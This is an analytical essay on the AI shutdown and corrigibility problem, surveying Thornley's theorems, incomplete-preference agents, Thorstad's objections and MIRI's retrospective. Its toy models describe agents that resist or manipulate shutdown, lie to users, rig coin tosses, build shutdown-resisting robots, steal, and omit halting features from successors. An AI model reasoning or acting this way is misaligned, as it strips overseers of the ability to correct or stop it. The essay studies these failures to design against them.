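The theorems of Soares and colleagues cover agents that can be described as expected utility maximisers. Thornley's theorems cover any agent whose choices satisfy a short list of conditions. To be sure that an agent will leave its button alone, a designer has to be sure that it violates at least one of these conditions. So for each condition, the designer needs to know whether anyone could train a useful agent to violate it and whether violating it would help.

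### Leave, prevent or cause

The agent in the First Theorem can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Suppose the chance of a press under these options is 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, respectively. The options change nothing else, so what happens if the button is pressed, or if it isn't, doesn't depend on which option the agent took.

Thornley assumes six things about the agent:

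1. Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead.
3. It doesn't care in itself whether it tried to manipulate the button.
4. If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind how probability is divided between them.
5. Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
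6. If it prefers one prospect to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one.

Let U be the prospect of continuing to run and P the prospect of shutting down. By the third and fourth assumptions, the agent values each prospect the same however it got there. Looking one step ahead, it therefore sees prevention as a 0.9 chance of U and a 0.1 chance of P, and leaving the button alone as an even chance of each. If it prefers U to P, the sixth assumption implies that it always chooses prevention. If it prefers P to U, it always causes a press.

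The proof doesn't depend on how much better U is. But it applies only to an agent that prefers one of the two, so a designer might hope to build an agent with no preference between them.

### Why the agent will usually have a preference

The Second Theorem makes that hope look slim. It also assumes completeness, which means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Exact indifference is fragile, because a slight improvement to one of two tied prospects makes the agent prefer it.

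Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long run before shutdown. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2. Then it must prefer a long run with 3 facts to that short run, and prefer the short run to a long run with 1. Each short run can tie with at most one long run, so at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long run are ties, and the agent has a preference about when it shuts down in at least 30.

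This explains why the range of safe values for a fixed shutdown reward was so narrow in 2015. The designer was trying to make the agent indifferent between its options, and almost any change in the agent's prospects would make it prefer one of them.

The Third Theorem shows that a patient agent, meaning one that will accept less now for more later, may interfere with the button even when it has to give up something it values to do so. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and doesn't mind whether it shuts down before or after a step in which it discovers nothing. By transitivity, it prefers discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first and then shutting down. It will therefore give up 50 facts at the first step to stay on for the second. A more patient agent would give up more, and patience is a large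 part of what makes an agent useful.

Thornley considered ways to avoid the theorems' conclusions. An agent that can't think one step ahead is useless. An impatient agent is safer only to the extent that it is less useful. Armstrong's correction term violates the first assumption and seemed somewhat promising, but Soares and colleagues had already shown how such agents fail.

Training an agent to dislike manipulating its button would break the third assumption. Thornley doubted that anyone could tell whether the training had worked. An agent punished for blocking the button might learn only not to block it, and later build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. Or its dislike might be strong enough in training but give way when the agent found an unusually good opportunity. The paper does not identify a condition for which the answer to both questions is clearly yes.

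### Dropping completeness

Thornley (2025) argues in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* for giving up completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences may have no preference between two prospects and still have none after one of them improves. Someone choosing ice cream might have no preference between pistachio and mint, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Giving each flavour a single number can't represent these preferences, because pistachio's number would have to equal the numbers for both kinds of mint, which must differ.

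The proposal is to train agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is one possible run of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The fact-finding agent would still prefer finding 5 facts to finding 4 in a long run, but would have no preference between any long run and any short one, even if the long run contained a million facts. Preferences here are defined only by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X, and lacks a preference if it picks at random.

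A competent agent in the real world can't choose with certainty how long it will run. Whatever it does, it should assign some probability to an early shutdown and some to a late one, so it is choosing between gambles that cover the same possible run lengths. It can have firm preferences between these gambles, which addresses the apparent problem of an agent choosing randomly whether to resist shutdown.

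To get those preferences, Thornley relies on a principle that any competent agent should satisfy. If a wheel decides which flavour of ice cream you get, and you have no preference between the flavours, you wouldn't pay a dollar to bias the wheel. Likewise, an agent with no preference between runs of different lengths should not give up anything to make one length more likely. Thornley calls this property neutrality.

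In the main example, the agent cares only about paperclips, and people want to shut it down. Resisting shutdown uses resources that would have made one paperclip.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown, because resisting makes a late shutdown more likely. A neutral agent attaches no value to that and compares the options separately for each shutdown time. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip rather than 0 if shutdown comes early, and 3 rather than 2 if it comes late, so it always allows shutdown.

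The argument holds only if resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off at one trajectory length and no better off at any other. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, because the agent can't use the time and energy it spends resisting to make paperclips.

### Weighing the lengths

Neutrality does not rank two options when one is better if shutdown comes early and the other is better if it comes late. For example, an agent could earn its user $1 now, or invest and earn $3 at the next step if it is still running. With a few more conditions, Thornley derives a stronger property, neutrality+, under which the agent adds up its expected utilities for each length of time it might run, ignoring how likely each length is. Earning $1 now gives 1 + 1 = 2 and investing gives 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

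Designers can give some lengths more weight than others by training the agent on choices between suitable gambles. This weighting avoids a fault of the corrected agent of 2015, which plans as if nobody will stop it. With a 0.9 chance of a press at noon, the corrected delivery robot chose a route with 10 parcels in the afternoon over one with 4 in the morning and 4 in the afternoon. Suppose a neutral+ agent gives a weight of 0.9 to stopping at noon and 0.1 to stopping in the evening. It scores the first route at 1 and the second at 4.4, so it takes the second.

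But training sets the weights, and they don't change with the real odds. If the chance of a press at noon fell to one in a thousand, the same robot would still take the second route, even though the first would now deliver about 10 parcels on average and the second 8.

The same indifference to the odds makes the agent reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, it can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. Either way, it will earn another $100 if it isn't shut down first. Its probability of avoiding shutdown that long is 0.99 if it earns the money honestly and 0.01 if it steals. Stealing yields a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late, so the agent steals, and its user gets $3 on average instead of $100. Thornley accepts this as a drawback, but points out that the agent lets people shut it down, after which they can retrain it to dislike stealing. They could then correct one bad habit after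 another, which isn't possible with an agent that resists the first correction.

### Money pumps and successors

Critics of incomplete preferences often cite money pumps, series of trades that leave an agent worse off by its own standards. Suppose the fact-finding agent is due a long run with 3 facts. It might swap this for a short run, and then swap the short run for a long run with 2 facts, since it has no preference between the options in either trade. An agent that foresaw such losses might complete its preferences to prevent them, and then it would care about shutdown again.

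Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. If it remembers that it gave up 3 facts, it can refuse to end with 2. Some philosophers think it is irrational to let past options affect a present choice. Thornley answers that a designer only needs the agent to be able to keep to a plan, which it clearly could, even if doing so is irrational in that sense.

A second kind of money pump is harder to dismiss because neutral agents also violate independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same third option shouldn't reverse a preference between them. This too might lead an agent to rewrite its preferences. Thornley replies on practical grounds that rewriting would be difficult and take resources, and that a neutral agent would do it in the way that took the fewest resources, probably where people could see it.

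The reply about successors is similar. An agent that wants help can copy itself, and the copies will be neutral too. To build a capable successor that isn't neutral, it would have to train one, and would then face the problem of getting that successor to do what it wants. People could also watch for such training more easily than for every possible form of resistance.

This is a fair answer for a successor that is itself an advanced AI, but the building-site game doesn't involve one. In that game, the 2015 agent gained 0.1 by leaving the halting feature out of its control software. A neutral agent can get the same gain whether shutdown comes early or late, so it leaves the feature out too.

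Thornley calls a wider group of such cases accidental resistance. For example, a paperclip agent might build its factory on top of the shutdown button only because that was the most convenient site. The suggested remedy is several separate ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance. This works for buttons but helps less if the accidental effect is on the people who would press them, as in Carey and Everitt's game, where manipulating users happens to make the agent's normal work go slightly better.

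### The coin game again

Soares and colleagues' example of the coin and mechanical arm also applies to agents with incomplete preferences. Thornley gives a version in which an agent has already secured $2. A coin toss will decide whether it can earn another $3, but if the toss goes well, people will probably shut it down before it can collect. The agent can build a robot in advance that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the toss goes well.

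| | Bad toss, late shutdown ($2) | Good toss, early shutdown ($2) | Good toss, late shutdown ($5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't build the robot | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Build it | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Given an early shutdown, the agent has $2 whether or not it builds the robot. Given a late one, it expects (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5)/0.6 = $2.50 without the robot and (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5)/0.9 = $3.33 with it. The agent builds the robot because doing so raises the amount it expects given a late shutdown. In other cases the agent will arrange its own shutdown if it gets bad news, as in the 2015 work.

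Thornley doesn't expect this to matter much in practice. The agent has to commit before it hears the news, because afterwards it has no reason to resist. Commitments also use resources. If the robot costs $1, the agent doesn't build it, though with equal weights on the two lengths it will pay up to about 42 cents.

The agent's recklessness might help people. Suppose it can build the robot secretly for 40 cents, with a 1% chance that people shut the agent down at once, or openly for 20 cents, with a 99% chance. It would build at either price. It ignores the odds of shutdown and builds the robot openly because that is cheaper.

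Christian Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt suggested another difficulty: an agent that has resisted and is still running may take this as evidence that it is powerful, and so expect to make more paperclips. If it then expected a total of 10 paperclips instead of 2, neutrality would no longer rule resistance out. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would make only a feeble attempt. In the example, such an attempt raises its chance of a late shutdown from 0.1 to 0.1001.

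### A committee of two

John Wentworth and David Lorell used incomplete preferences differently, in a proposal for a toy problem nearly identical to that of Soares and colleagues. Their agent is a committee of two subagents that acts only on plans both accept. One subagent wants the normal work done and judges each plan as if something outside the game had fixed the button as unpressed. The other wants a proper shutdown and judges each plan as if something had fixed the button as pressed. Neither thinks any plan could affect whether the button is pressed, so neither will give anything up to affect it. The coin trick fails too, because the first subagent learns nothing about the coin from a button fixed from outside.

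A committee that needs agreement also needs a rule for when its members disagree. On some views, an agent without a preference sticks with the status quo. Thornley, who cites earlier work by Wentworth and Lorell as an example of such a view, objects that some sets of options have no obvious status quo.

The committee also appears to share a weakness with causal indifference, which also holds the button's state fixed. If lying to users slightly improves the normal work, the first subagent favours the lie. The second doesn't object as long as the lie wouldn't affect the shutdown, which it takes as given. The committee then lies, and the users who needed to press the button don't press it.

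### Training agents to choose at random

Unlike most earlier proposals, Thornley's included a way to train the agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning is unsuitable because in the usual environments there is always a best policy that never chooses at random. Thornley's method instead has the agent play the same short game several times, with its memory erased between rounds, and reduces its reward each time it repeats a length it has already chosen. Thornley calls this Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST.

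Suppose a good performance earns 1 and each repeat multiplies the reward by 0.9. Over two rounds, an agent that always picks the short game earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. It can't alternate, because it doesn't remember the first round. It does best by tossing a fair coin each time, which makes it repeat itself half the time and earn 1 + 0.95 = 1.95 on average.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tried this on simple agents in gridworlds, where the agent collects coins and can step on a button that delays shutdown. They measured neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice of episode length, and usefulness as the share of available coins it collects given the length it has picked. With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent picks each half the time, about 0.47 if it picks one 90% of the time, and 0 if it always picks the same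 one. The agents learned to do well on both measures, which Thornley and colleagues called "some initial evidence" that the method could work for advanced agents.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues extended the tests to deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network chooses the moves, and to two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned. They report that the trained agents were also neutral and useful in situations they had not been trained on.

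These results support the first step in Thornley's argument, that designers can train agents to choose at random between run lengths. The measures don't test whether such an agent would refuse to give anything up for a better chance of a long run, the behaviour that matters for shutdown. Thornley and colleagues rely on the theory for that claim.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) disputes what people infer from Thornley's proofs, but not the proofs themselves. He argues that neither the theorems nor the existing tests on language models establish that it is difficult to build a competent agent that will shut down on request when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

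Thorstad gives the example of walking his dog, which picks up something disgusting and drops it when told to. The dog prefers to eat the thing, but given the command to drop it, the dog prefers not to. The agent in the First Theorem decides what to do about its button before anyone has asked it for anything, so Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a person may ask the agent to shut down.

One way a shutdown request could change the agent's mind is by giving it evidence that something is wrong. Suppose that carrying on is normally worth 10 to the agent, a catastrophe is worth −1,000, and shutting down is worth 0. If the agent puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, carrying on is worth about 9, so it prefers to carry on. If a request raises its estimate to 5%, carrying on is worth −40.5, so it prefers to shut down. This agent can satisfy all six of Thornley's assumptions. Thorstad acknowledges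 that it is the robot of the off-switch game in another setting.

Once people have made a request, interfering with the button also means defying them. An agent that cares about people's wishes may not mind touching a button, but it will object to touching it in order to defy them. Thorstad concludes that such an agent violates the assumption of indifference to button manipulation once a request has been made. Thornley had argued that nobody could be confident of training an agent to be reliably averse to manipulation. Thorstad answers that designers need to train that aversion only if the agent is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore people who beg it to stop. An agent can fall well short of doing everything people want without being that bad.

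This is a good objection to treating the theorems as a forecast, because Thornley states them conditionally and an agent that respects requests doesn't meet the conditions. But it doesn't give a designer a guarantee, since Thorstad's agent shuts down only if it cares enough about catastrophes or about what people want, and believes what they tell it. Carey's faulty robot also received a clear order, but ignored it because its reward function had one wrong sign.

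Thorstad also argues that neutral agents give up too much performance. He compares them to a person who reasons that he will either go to jail for tax evasion or not, and that in both cases he'll be better off if he hasn't paid his taxes. In a gridworld where the game lasts two steps and a button adds three more, an ordinary agent presses the button to reach more coins, while a neutral agent presses it half the time. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long one 3, the neutral agent collects 2 on average and still gets the maximum score for usefulness. If the long game offers 100, it collects 50.5 on average, and the loss grows without limit as the long game offers more. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure isn't usefulness in the ordinary sense.

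Thornley had already answered the comparison in a footnote about a similar case from the philosopher James Joyce. A shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether or not you come back to a smashed windscreen, you'll wish you had kept the money, but you should still pay because paying makes the damage less likely. Ignoring that effect would be a mistake because you prefer an intact windscreen. The neutral agent has no corresponding preference for a longer run, so by its own standards it makes no mistake in ignoring how its actions affect the chance of one.

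The reply defends the agent's reasoning, but Thorstad's complaint is about what the agent's users lose, and they may well want the longer run. Thornley partly answers this by arguing that agents in the real world would choose between gambles over the same run lengths, so they wouldn't decide at random whether to finish a job. But they would still ignore the chance of being stopped, which in the stealing example costs the user $97 out of $100. Whether that is too much depends on how likely an ordinary agent is to resist shutdown, and Thorstad wants more evidence on that.

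### Which assumption was at fault

The theorems convincingly explain the earliest failures. An agent with complete preferences will nearly always care about when it stops, so a parcel robot disconnects its button, and a fixed shutdown reward works only within a narrow range. Dropping completeness removes that reason to interfere, and in the paperclip example the agent behaves differently as a result.

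Thornley's theorems do not explain the later failures, because the corrected agent of 2015 violates their first assumption and the neutral agent violates completeness. Both agents leave the halting feature out of the construction software, and both will rig a coin toss. In the coin games, each agent judges an action by how things go *given* a particular result, such as an unpressed button or a late shutdown, and can improve that score by changing which cases produce the result. This step does not appear in any of Thornley's conditions. On the building site, neither agent has a reason to use resources to keep other machines stoppable. The theorems do not cover this either, because they concern only the agent's own button.

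Thornley's theorems list assumptions that together produce the bad behaviour. An agent must violate at least one of them to be safe, but violating one is not enough. This reverses the direction of reasoning in Lakatos's classroom, where a counterexample leads the class back to a particular step of the proof.

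## The dispute over what the toy models showed, 2021–2026

Soares and colleagues ended "Corrigibility" by warning readers not to take its model too literally. They had no plans to install real buttons. Their framework was a search for a formula that combines two utility functions, and they thought it would quite likely "look nothing like" the eventual theory. But they expected that in any framework it would be difficult to stop an intelligent agent from deceiving or manipulating programmers whose goals differed from its own.

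The 2015 theorems don't establish this wider difficulty, because they cover only agents that maximise one utility function. A decade later, researchers were still arguing about whether the small games gave any evidence for it.

### MIRI's retrospective

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that calls for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. MIRI looks back on the research in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, a page of the book's online resources. The page describes the simplest version of the problem as an AI that switches from one utility function to another when somebody presses a button. An imaginary computer scientist proposes a series of fixes, and the list ends with the words "And so on." The last fix described makes the AI act as if nobody could ever press the button, so it frightens its users after every setback to get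 them to press it. The coin and mechanical arm examples exposed the same fault in 2015.

MIRI ran workshops on the problem for mathematicians, including a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, "but nobody came up with a really good idea". The researchers concede that this effort was far from exhaustive. People have put far more effort into string theory, and nobody offers corrigibility researchers the seven-figure salaries available for making AI more capable. MIRI also had trouble explaining the puzzle to grantmakers and journal editors, because many people saw simple mathematics and concluded that MIRI expected AI to be simple and mathematical.

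MIRI concludes that the trouble with the toy models suggests the problem is hard in reality too. If there were a natural way for an AI to let people fix their mistakes, one might hope to find a simple version of it in a toy model, and "all the extra complications in the real world don't make the problem easier".

Much of MIRI's pessimism may rest on this step. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a forum post that reprints the page, reports that an earlier draft named the intuitions gained from this research as the real reason for MIRI's strong confidence that the problem is hard. MIRI cut the sentence, though the post's author thought it should have gone in the book. One commenter thought it was crazy to rely on intuitions nobody else can inspect when the subject is human extinction. The author replied that experts have such intuitions all the time, and that they should admit it and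 then try to spell them out.

MIRI also regrets the name "shutdown problem" and would now prefer something like "preference-learning problem". On this view, a button press gives the AI one more yes-or-no answer about what it should want. An AI that learns its preferences from people can go wrong in the same ways as one with a button. It might remove the machinery that adjusts its preferences, or manipulate people into expressing preferences that are easy to satisfy. It might also predict where its learning will end up, then ignore people who are urgently warning that the learning process contains a mistake. This last failure is fully updated deference, Yudkowsky's objection to the off-switch game. The new name connects two lines of research that had mostly developed separately. It also raises the standard for a solution, because a formula for switching between two known goals doesn't explain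 how an agent could learn a goal that nobody has written down.

### Would a real solution show up in a small game?

MIRI's inference depends on how likely a real solution is to have a counterpart in the toy model, and how likely people were to find that counterpart. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a real solution exists, a 90% chance that such a solution would have a toy counterpart, and an 80% chance that the workshops would find that counterpart if it existed. The workshops would then succeed in 72% of the cases where a solution exists. Their failure lowers the chance that one exists from 50% to 0.14/(0.14 + 0.5), or about 22%.

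If a real solution had only a 30% chance of showing up in the toy model, the same failure would lower the estimate to about 43%. The estimate would fall to 42% if a real solution were 90% likely to have a counterpart in the toy model but the workshops had only a 30% chance of finding it. MIRI describes the search as small, so the workshops alone shouldn't change anyone's mind very much.

A proof of impossibility would be stronger evidence, since it doesn't depend on how hard anyone has looked. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* contains one, but it rules out only agents that satisfy both sane bets and weak indifference, and a designer can give up either condition. Holtman has pointed out that MIRI never proved a general impossibility result, only that one approach failed.

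The remark about extra complications is most convincing when it concerns the agent's surroundings. A real machine might someday be able to arrange for people to stop it after bad news and leave it running after good news. A design meant to work everywhere has to work in that situation, and adding more coins, people and buttons won't fix a formula that fails with one of each. MIRI compares the games to textbook exercises about a perfect sphere rolling down a perfectly smooth slope, since anyone who can't solve those will have even more trouble with realistic problems.

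But a small game can also restrict the design, and then the argument fails. If no cardboard bridge can hold a bicycle, none will hold a lorry, but this is no evidence against steel. The shutdown games simplify the agent's surroundings by allowing only a few actions, but they also restrict its design by requiring it to maximise a single utility function.

A more complicated environment sometimes helps. In the 2015 game, the range of safe shutdown rewards widened when manipulation used up more of the agent's utility. In the File Deletion Game, sending one message removed the assistant's reason to bypass the person. MIRI could fairly answer that a very capable agent would find manipulation easy, and that the message helps only because the assistant already shares the person's goal.

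*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* uses the example of a shipbuilder to explain why the usual engineering method of building something, watching it fail and trying again isn't enough without theory. The builder can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake. The tests reveal leaks, drag and bad reactions to certain loads, which are easy to fix. But the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, so the builder must also estimate the greatest stress that waves can produce, work out how strong each part has to be, and allow for salt, collisions and human error. A builder who fixes only the faults that appear on the lake will end up with a ship that isn't strong enough. AI developers face an added difficulty, because they can train a model out of a bad behaviour without learning whether they removed its cause or only taught the model to pass the test.

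This is a good case for having a theory, but it doesn't show that expected utility maximisation is the right one. The shipbuilder can test the strength of each component separately, but the essay concedes that nobody confidently knows any details of how future AI systems will work inside.

### What the games build into the agent

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences satisfy a few conditions, including completeness, chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function. Jan Kulveit, in the discussion under *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, called this account of rationality a dead end and argued that a toy environment that assumes it, along with a clean division between beliefs and goals, makes corrigibility somewhere between hard to reason about and unsolvable.

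Kulveit's evidence was that the theory describes people, states, companies, animals and language models poorly. Evolution has been optimising animals for a very long time, yet they are nothing like utility maximisers. Kulveit thought this must be partly because computation uses energy, which the theory ignores. Kulveit preferred theories that penalise an agent for processing information, though even these may be incomplete. An account of corrigibility would probably also have to cover how an agent is composed of parts and what preferences it has about its own thinking.

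One defender compared utility theory to Newton's theory of gravity, which has flaws but is still good enough that nobody should dismiss its predictions at will. Utility theory had been the foundation of game theory and much of microeconomics. A critic replied that physicists know where Newton's theory stops working, while nobody has a comparable rule for utility theory. Another critic asked the defender to name three successful predictions that utility theory had made.

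Some people who shared Kulveit's doubts about MIRI thought this was the wrong target. One hadn't seen a compelling case that being willing to fall for money pumps would make a capable AI corrigible. Another commenter challenged the critics to describe a very intelligent agent that violates the theory, has a goal people can switch with a button, and avoids all the known failures. A third proposed Thornley's agents with incomplete preferences, adding that only some ways of making decisions with such preferences would allow shutdown.

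*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* argues for incomplete preferences from the game itself. Suppose an agent repeatedly gets the chance to spend resources to have its shutdown button pressed or to keep it unpressed. People want it to decline every time, even after good luck makes running more valuable. An agent with a single utility function would then start spending resources to keep running, as in the 2015 lottery example, so an agent that still declines must have incomplete preferences. On this reading, the game shows that the behaviour people want conflicts with the kind of agent they assumed, and the sensible response is to try another kind.

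That answers MIRI only in part, because dropping the assumption removes some of the failures but not all. Thornley's paperclip agent no longer resists shutdown, but it still leaves the halting feature out of its construction software, and it will rig a coin toss if doing so takes few enough resources. A failure that occurs under more than one theory of preference is better evidence about real machines than one that depends on a single theory. The building-site example therefore supports MIRI's pessimism more strongly than the theorems about fixed shutdown rewards do.

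One commenter said that properly justifying MIRI's confidence would take about 20 papers, each examining a different setting and weakening the assumptions, with impossibility theorems and a list of all the ways around them. The commenter guessed that MIRI hadn't written them partly because the papers might seem arbitrary and partly because the researchers believed in their original setting. Thornley's theorems, which cover whole classes of agents, are a step towards such a collection.

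The games also give every agent an ordinary goal in addition to its button. Peter McCluskey argued in the same discussion that Harms's proposal to make corrigibility the only goal undermines MIRI's confidence, because such an agent has no other goal to protect. Someone replied that instilling this goal is the hardest part. An AI that wanted something else would have good reason to behave the same way during testing, and current training methods offer no way to tell the two apart.

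Harms took a position between them. Harms thought a corrigible agent might be possible without a major theoretical breakthrough, but would not bet a career on it, "much less the world". There were theoretical arguments that a nearly corrigible agent would become fully corrigible and others that it would become less so, and Harms couldn't see why Soares and Yudkowsky were so sure which would happen. Harms thought people would basically have to test it. According to Wiblin's October 2025 interview with Harms, essentially no empirical work on the proposal had followed.

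### Embedded and autonomous toy models

MIRI's comparison with a sphere on a slope assumes that the shutdown games are like exercises in mechanics. In the philosophy of science, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) argue in *Understanding (With) Toy Models* that whether a very simple model can explain anything real depends partly on whether it belongs to a well-confirmed theory.

A model of the Sun and one planet belongs to Newtonian mechanics, so they call it embedded. It leaves out the other planets and moons, but astronomers can use the theory to add them back and work out how the orbit changes.

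Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation has no such theory behind it, so they call it autonomous. Two kinds of agents start at random positions on a grid. An agent moves to an empty spot if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, so one with eight neighbours stays if at least three are. Even so, the grid soon separates into single-kind blocks. The model ignores income and education, and no established theory specifies how to add them or what difference they would make.

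According to Reutlinger and colleagues, an embedded toy model shows how something actually happens if the background theory justifies the model's simplifications in a way that leaves the explanatory assumptions true, or close to it. They argue that some autonomous models show only how something *could* happen. Schelling's model shows that segregation can arise among people without strongly racist attitudes, but doesn't establish that it arose this way in Chicago.

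A toy model counts as embedded in a theory only if the theory is well confirmed for the kind of thing the model describes. Reutlinger and colleagues discuss an economic model that treats trades between people like collisions between gas molecules. They class it as autonomous because its mathematics comes from statistical mechanics, which physicists have confirmed for gases but nobody has confirmed for economies. A defender of MIRI could say that the shutdown games are embedded in expected utility theory, but if Kulveit is right about that theory, the games are autonomous too.

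A modeller can also defend a false assumption by showing that it does not affect the result. This defence is plausible for the number of actions in a shutdown game, but not for the assumption that the agent has a single utility function. Agents with incomplete preferences, which have no such function, allow shutdown in some games where ordinary utility maximisers resist it.

By these standards, the games show how an agent could tamper with its shutdown button without anyone giving it a desire to survive. This is worth knowing because many people would assume that such a desire was necessary. Reutlinger and colleagues also value toy models as starting points for less idealised ones, and the shutdown games have served this purpose, for example in Holtman's simulated factory. But to predict what real AI systems will do, researchers need evidence that those systems resemble the agents in the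 games.

The economist Robert Sugden, who also wrote about Schelling's model, proposed a looser test in 2000. He argued that a model describes an imaginary world, and that people can draw conclusions about the real world from it if the imaginary one is credible, much as they draw conclusions about one city from studying several others. Whether the shutdown games pass this test depends on whether a single-minded maximiser is a credible future machine, and Kulveit and MIRI's defenders disagree about that.

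Other philosophers expect less resemblance between a model and its target. Nguyen (2019), in *It's not a game*, argues that a toy model can be accurate without resembling its target, if people interpret it properly, because it trades precision for generality. On this reading, the coin game is about any agent that judges its actions by how things go when nobody presses the button. Such an agent has a reason to influence in which cases the button goes unpressed, whatever else is true of it.

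In *Talk about toy models*, Luczak (2017) argues that toy models can serve important purposes without representing anything. The coin game served one such purpose in 2015 by showing that a particular formula violates two of the desiderata. The proof would hold even if nobody ever built a machine like the agent in the game.

### Had someone already solved it?

In its argument, MIRI also assumes that the toy problem is still unsolved, which Holtman disputes. In a forum comment listing mathematical work on corrigibility, Holtman wrote that the 2015 paper "famously failed" to work out the details of Armstrong's method and "somehow launched the myth that corrigibility is super-hard". In a comment on another researcher's draft, Holtman called the criteria the 2015 paper's main historical contribution and credited Armstrong and O'Rourke with a correct design in 2017.

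Holtman at first attributed the 2015 failure partly to a model that places the agent's utility function outside the physical world. Holtman later withdrew this explanation and attributed the failure to the formula's use of a conditional probability instead of a counterfactual, as Soares and colleagues had suspected. The later games mostly support this view. Causal indifference, which uses a counterfactual, passes both the coin game and the building-site game, but it fails Carey and Everitt's manipulation game.

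A reader of MIRI's retrospective came to a similar view by trying the puzzle. The reader had an idea within seconds, found no flaw in it after a few minutes, and wrote it up. Another researcher suggested comparing it with Armstrong's old papers, and the idea turned out to be utility indifference with a known fix.

The reader's version takes place in London. Bob is heading for Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice has a radio transmitter with a button. If anyone presses it, Bob must go to St Paul's Cathedral instead, and his pay changes to make up for the difference in travel time. Suppose that at 11 p.m. he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral. He expects £40 if he continues to the bridge, and £30 plus an extra £10 if he has to turn towards the cathedral, so he has no reason to care whether the button is pressed. Bob's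 contract can list the payment for every possible time and place, or an accountant can work it out afterwards, so the button doesn't have to calculate anything.

The coin trick doesn't work on Bob either. The contract uses the traffic at the moment of the press, so he gains nothing by rigging the button to go off whenever there is a jam.

But Bob won't prepare for Alice to press the button, as the reader pointed out. Suppose that at 11 p.m. he can take a direct route to the bridge, which takes 20 minutes, or a route that takes 21 minutes but passes close to the cathedral. Alice may press the button at 11.10. By then, he would be 10 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral on the direct route, or 11 minutes from the bridge and 5 from the cathedral on the other.

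| | Direct route | Route near the cathedral |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if Alice doesn't press | £40 | £39 |
| Arrival at the cathedral if she does | 11.40 | 11.15 |
| Pay for that arrival | £20 | £45 |
| Adjustment | +£20 | −£6 |
| Total pay if she presses | £40 | £39 |

Bob takes the direct route even if he is certain that Alice will press the button, so he reaches the cathedral 25 minutes later than he could have. Without the adjustment, he would take the other route whenever the chance that she would press it was above 1 in 26. The corrected delivery robot of 2015 planned just as badly, for the same reason.

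The reader believed that the contract "fully solves the narrow problem" of switching goals without giving the AI a reason to control the switch, and wondered why the book treated this as open when Soares, who co-wrote it, had taken part in the original discussions. This is a fair complaint about MIRI's list of failed ideas, which stops at a fault that Armstrong and O'Rourke had repaired by 2017. But MIRI also asked for an AI that would put the same button on any robots it built. The London game doesn't test this requirement because it has no robots, and when Holtman gave a simulated agent this kind of compensation, the agent had no preference about whether its second production line would halt on command.

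Other researchers have also addressed whether the problem is solved. Nayebi presents "the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game". Hudson writes that earlier work doesn't specify any goal that is both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives, and offers a way to construct one. These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because each depends on a different idea of the problem.

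| Source | Verdict | What would count as a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Holtman | Mostly solved | Proofs that an agent has the listed properties, under stated conditions |
| The London reader | Solved in its narrow form | Switching goals with no incentive to control the button |
| Nayebi | Solved by the new design | Guaranteed deference in the off-switch game |
| Hudson | Unsolved by earlier work | A goal that accepts updates without losing performance |
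| MIRI | No really good idea yet | A stable agent that also keeps the machines it builds correctable |

### Holtman and Turner

Holtman had already had this argument in 2021, after he linked to the car factory paper in a forum post. According to its abstract, the paper presents a safety layer that adds corrigibility to "arbitrarily advanced" utility maximisers. Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read the paper, replied that the abstract made "very large claims" and that he would be very surprised if the paper fulfilled them. Alex Turner, who studies why AI systems might seek power, agreed.

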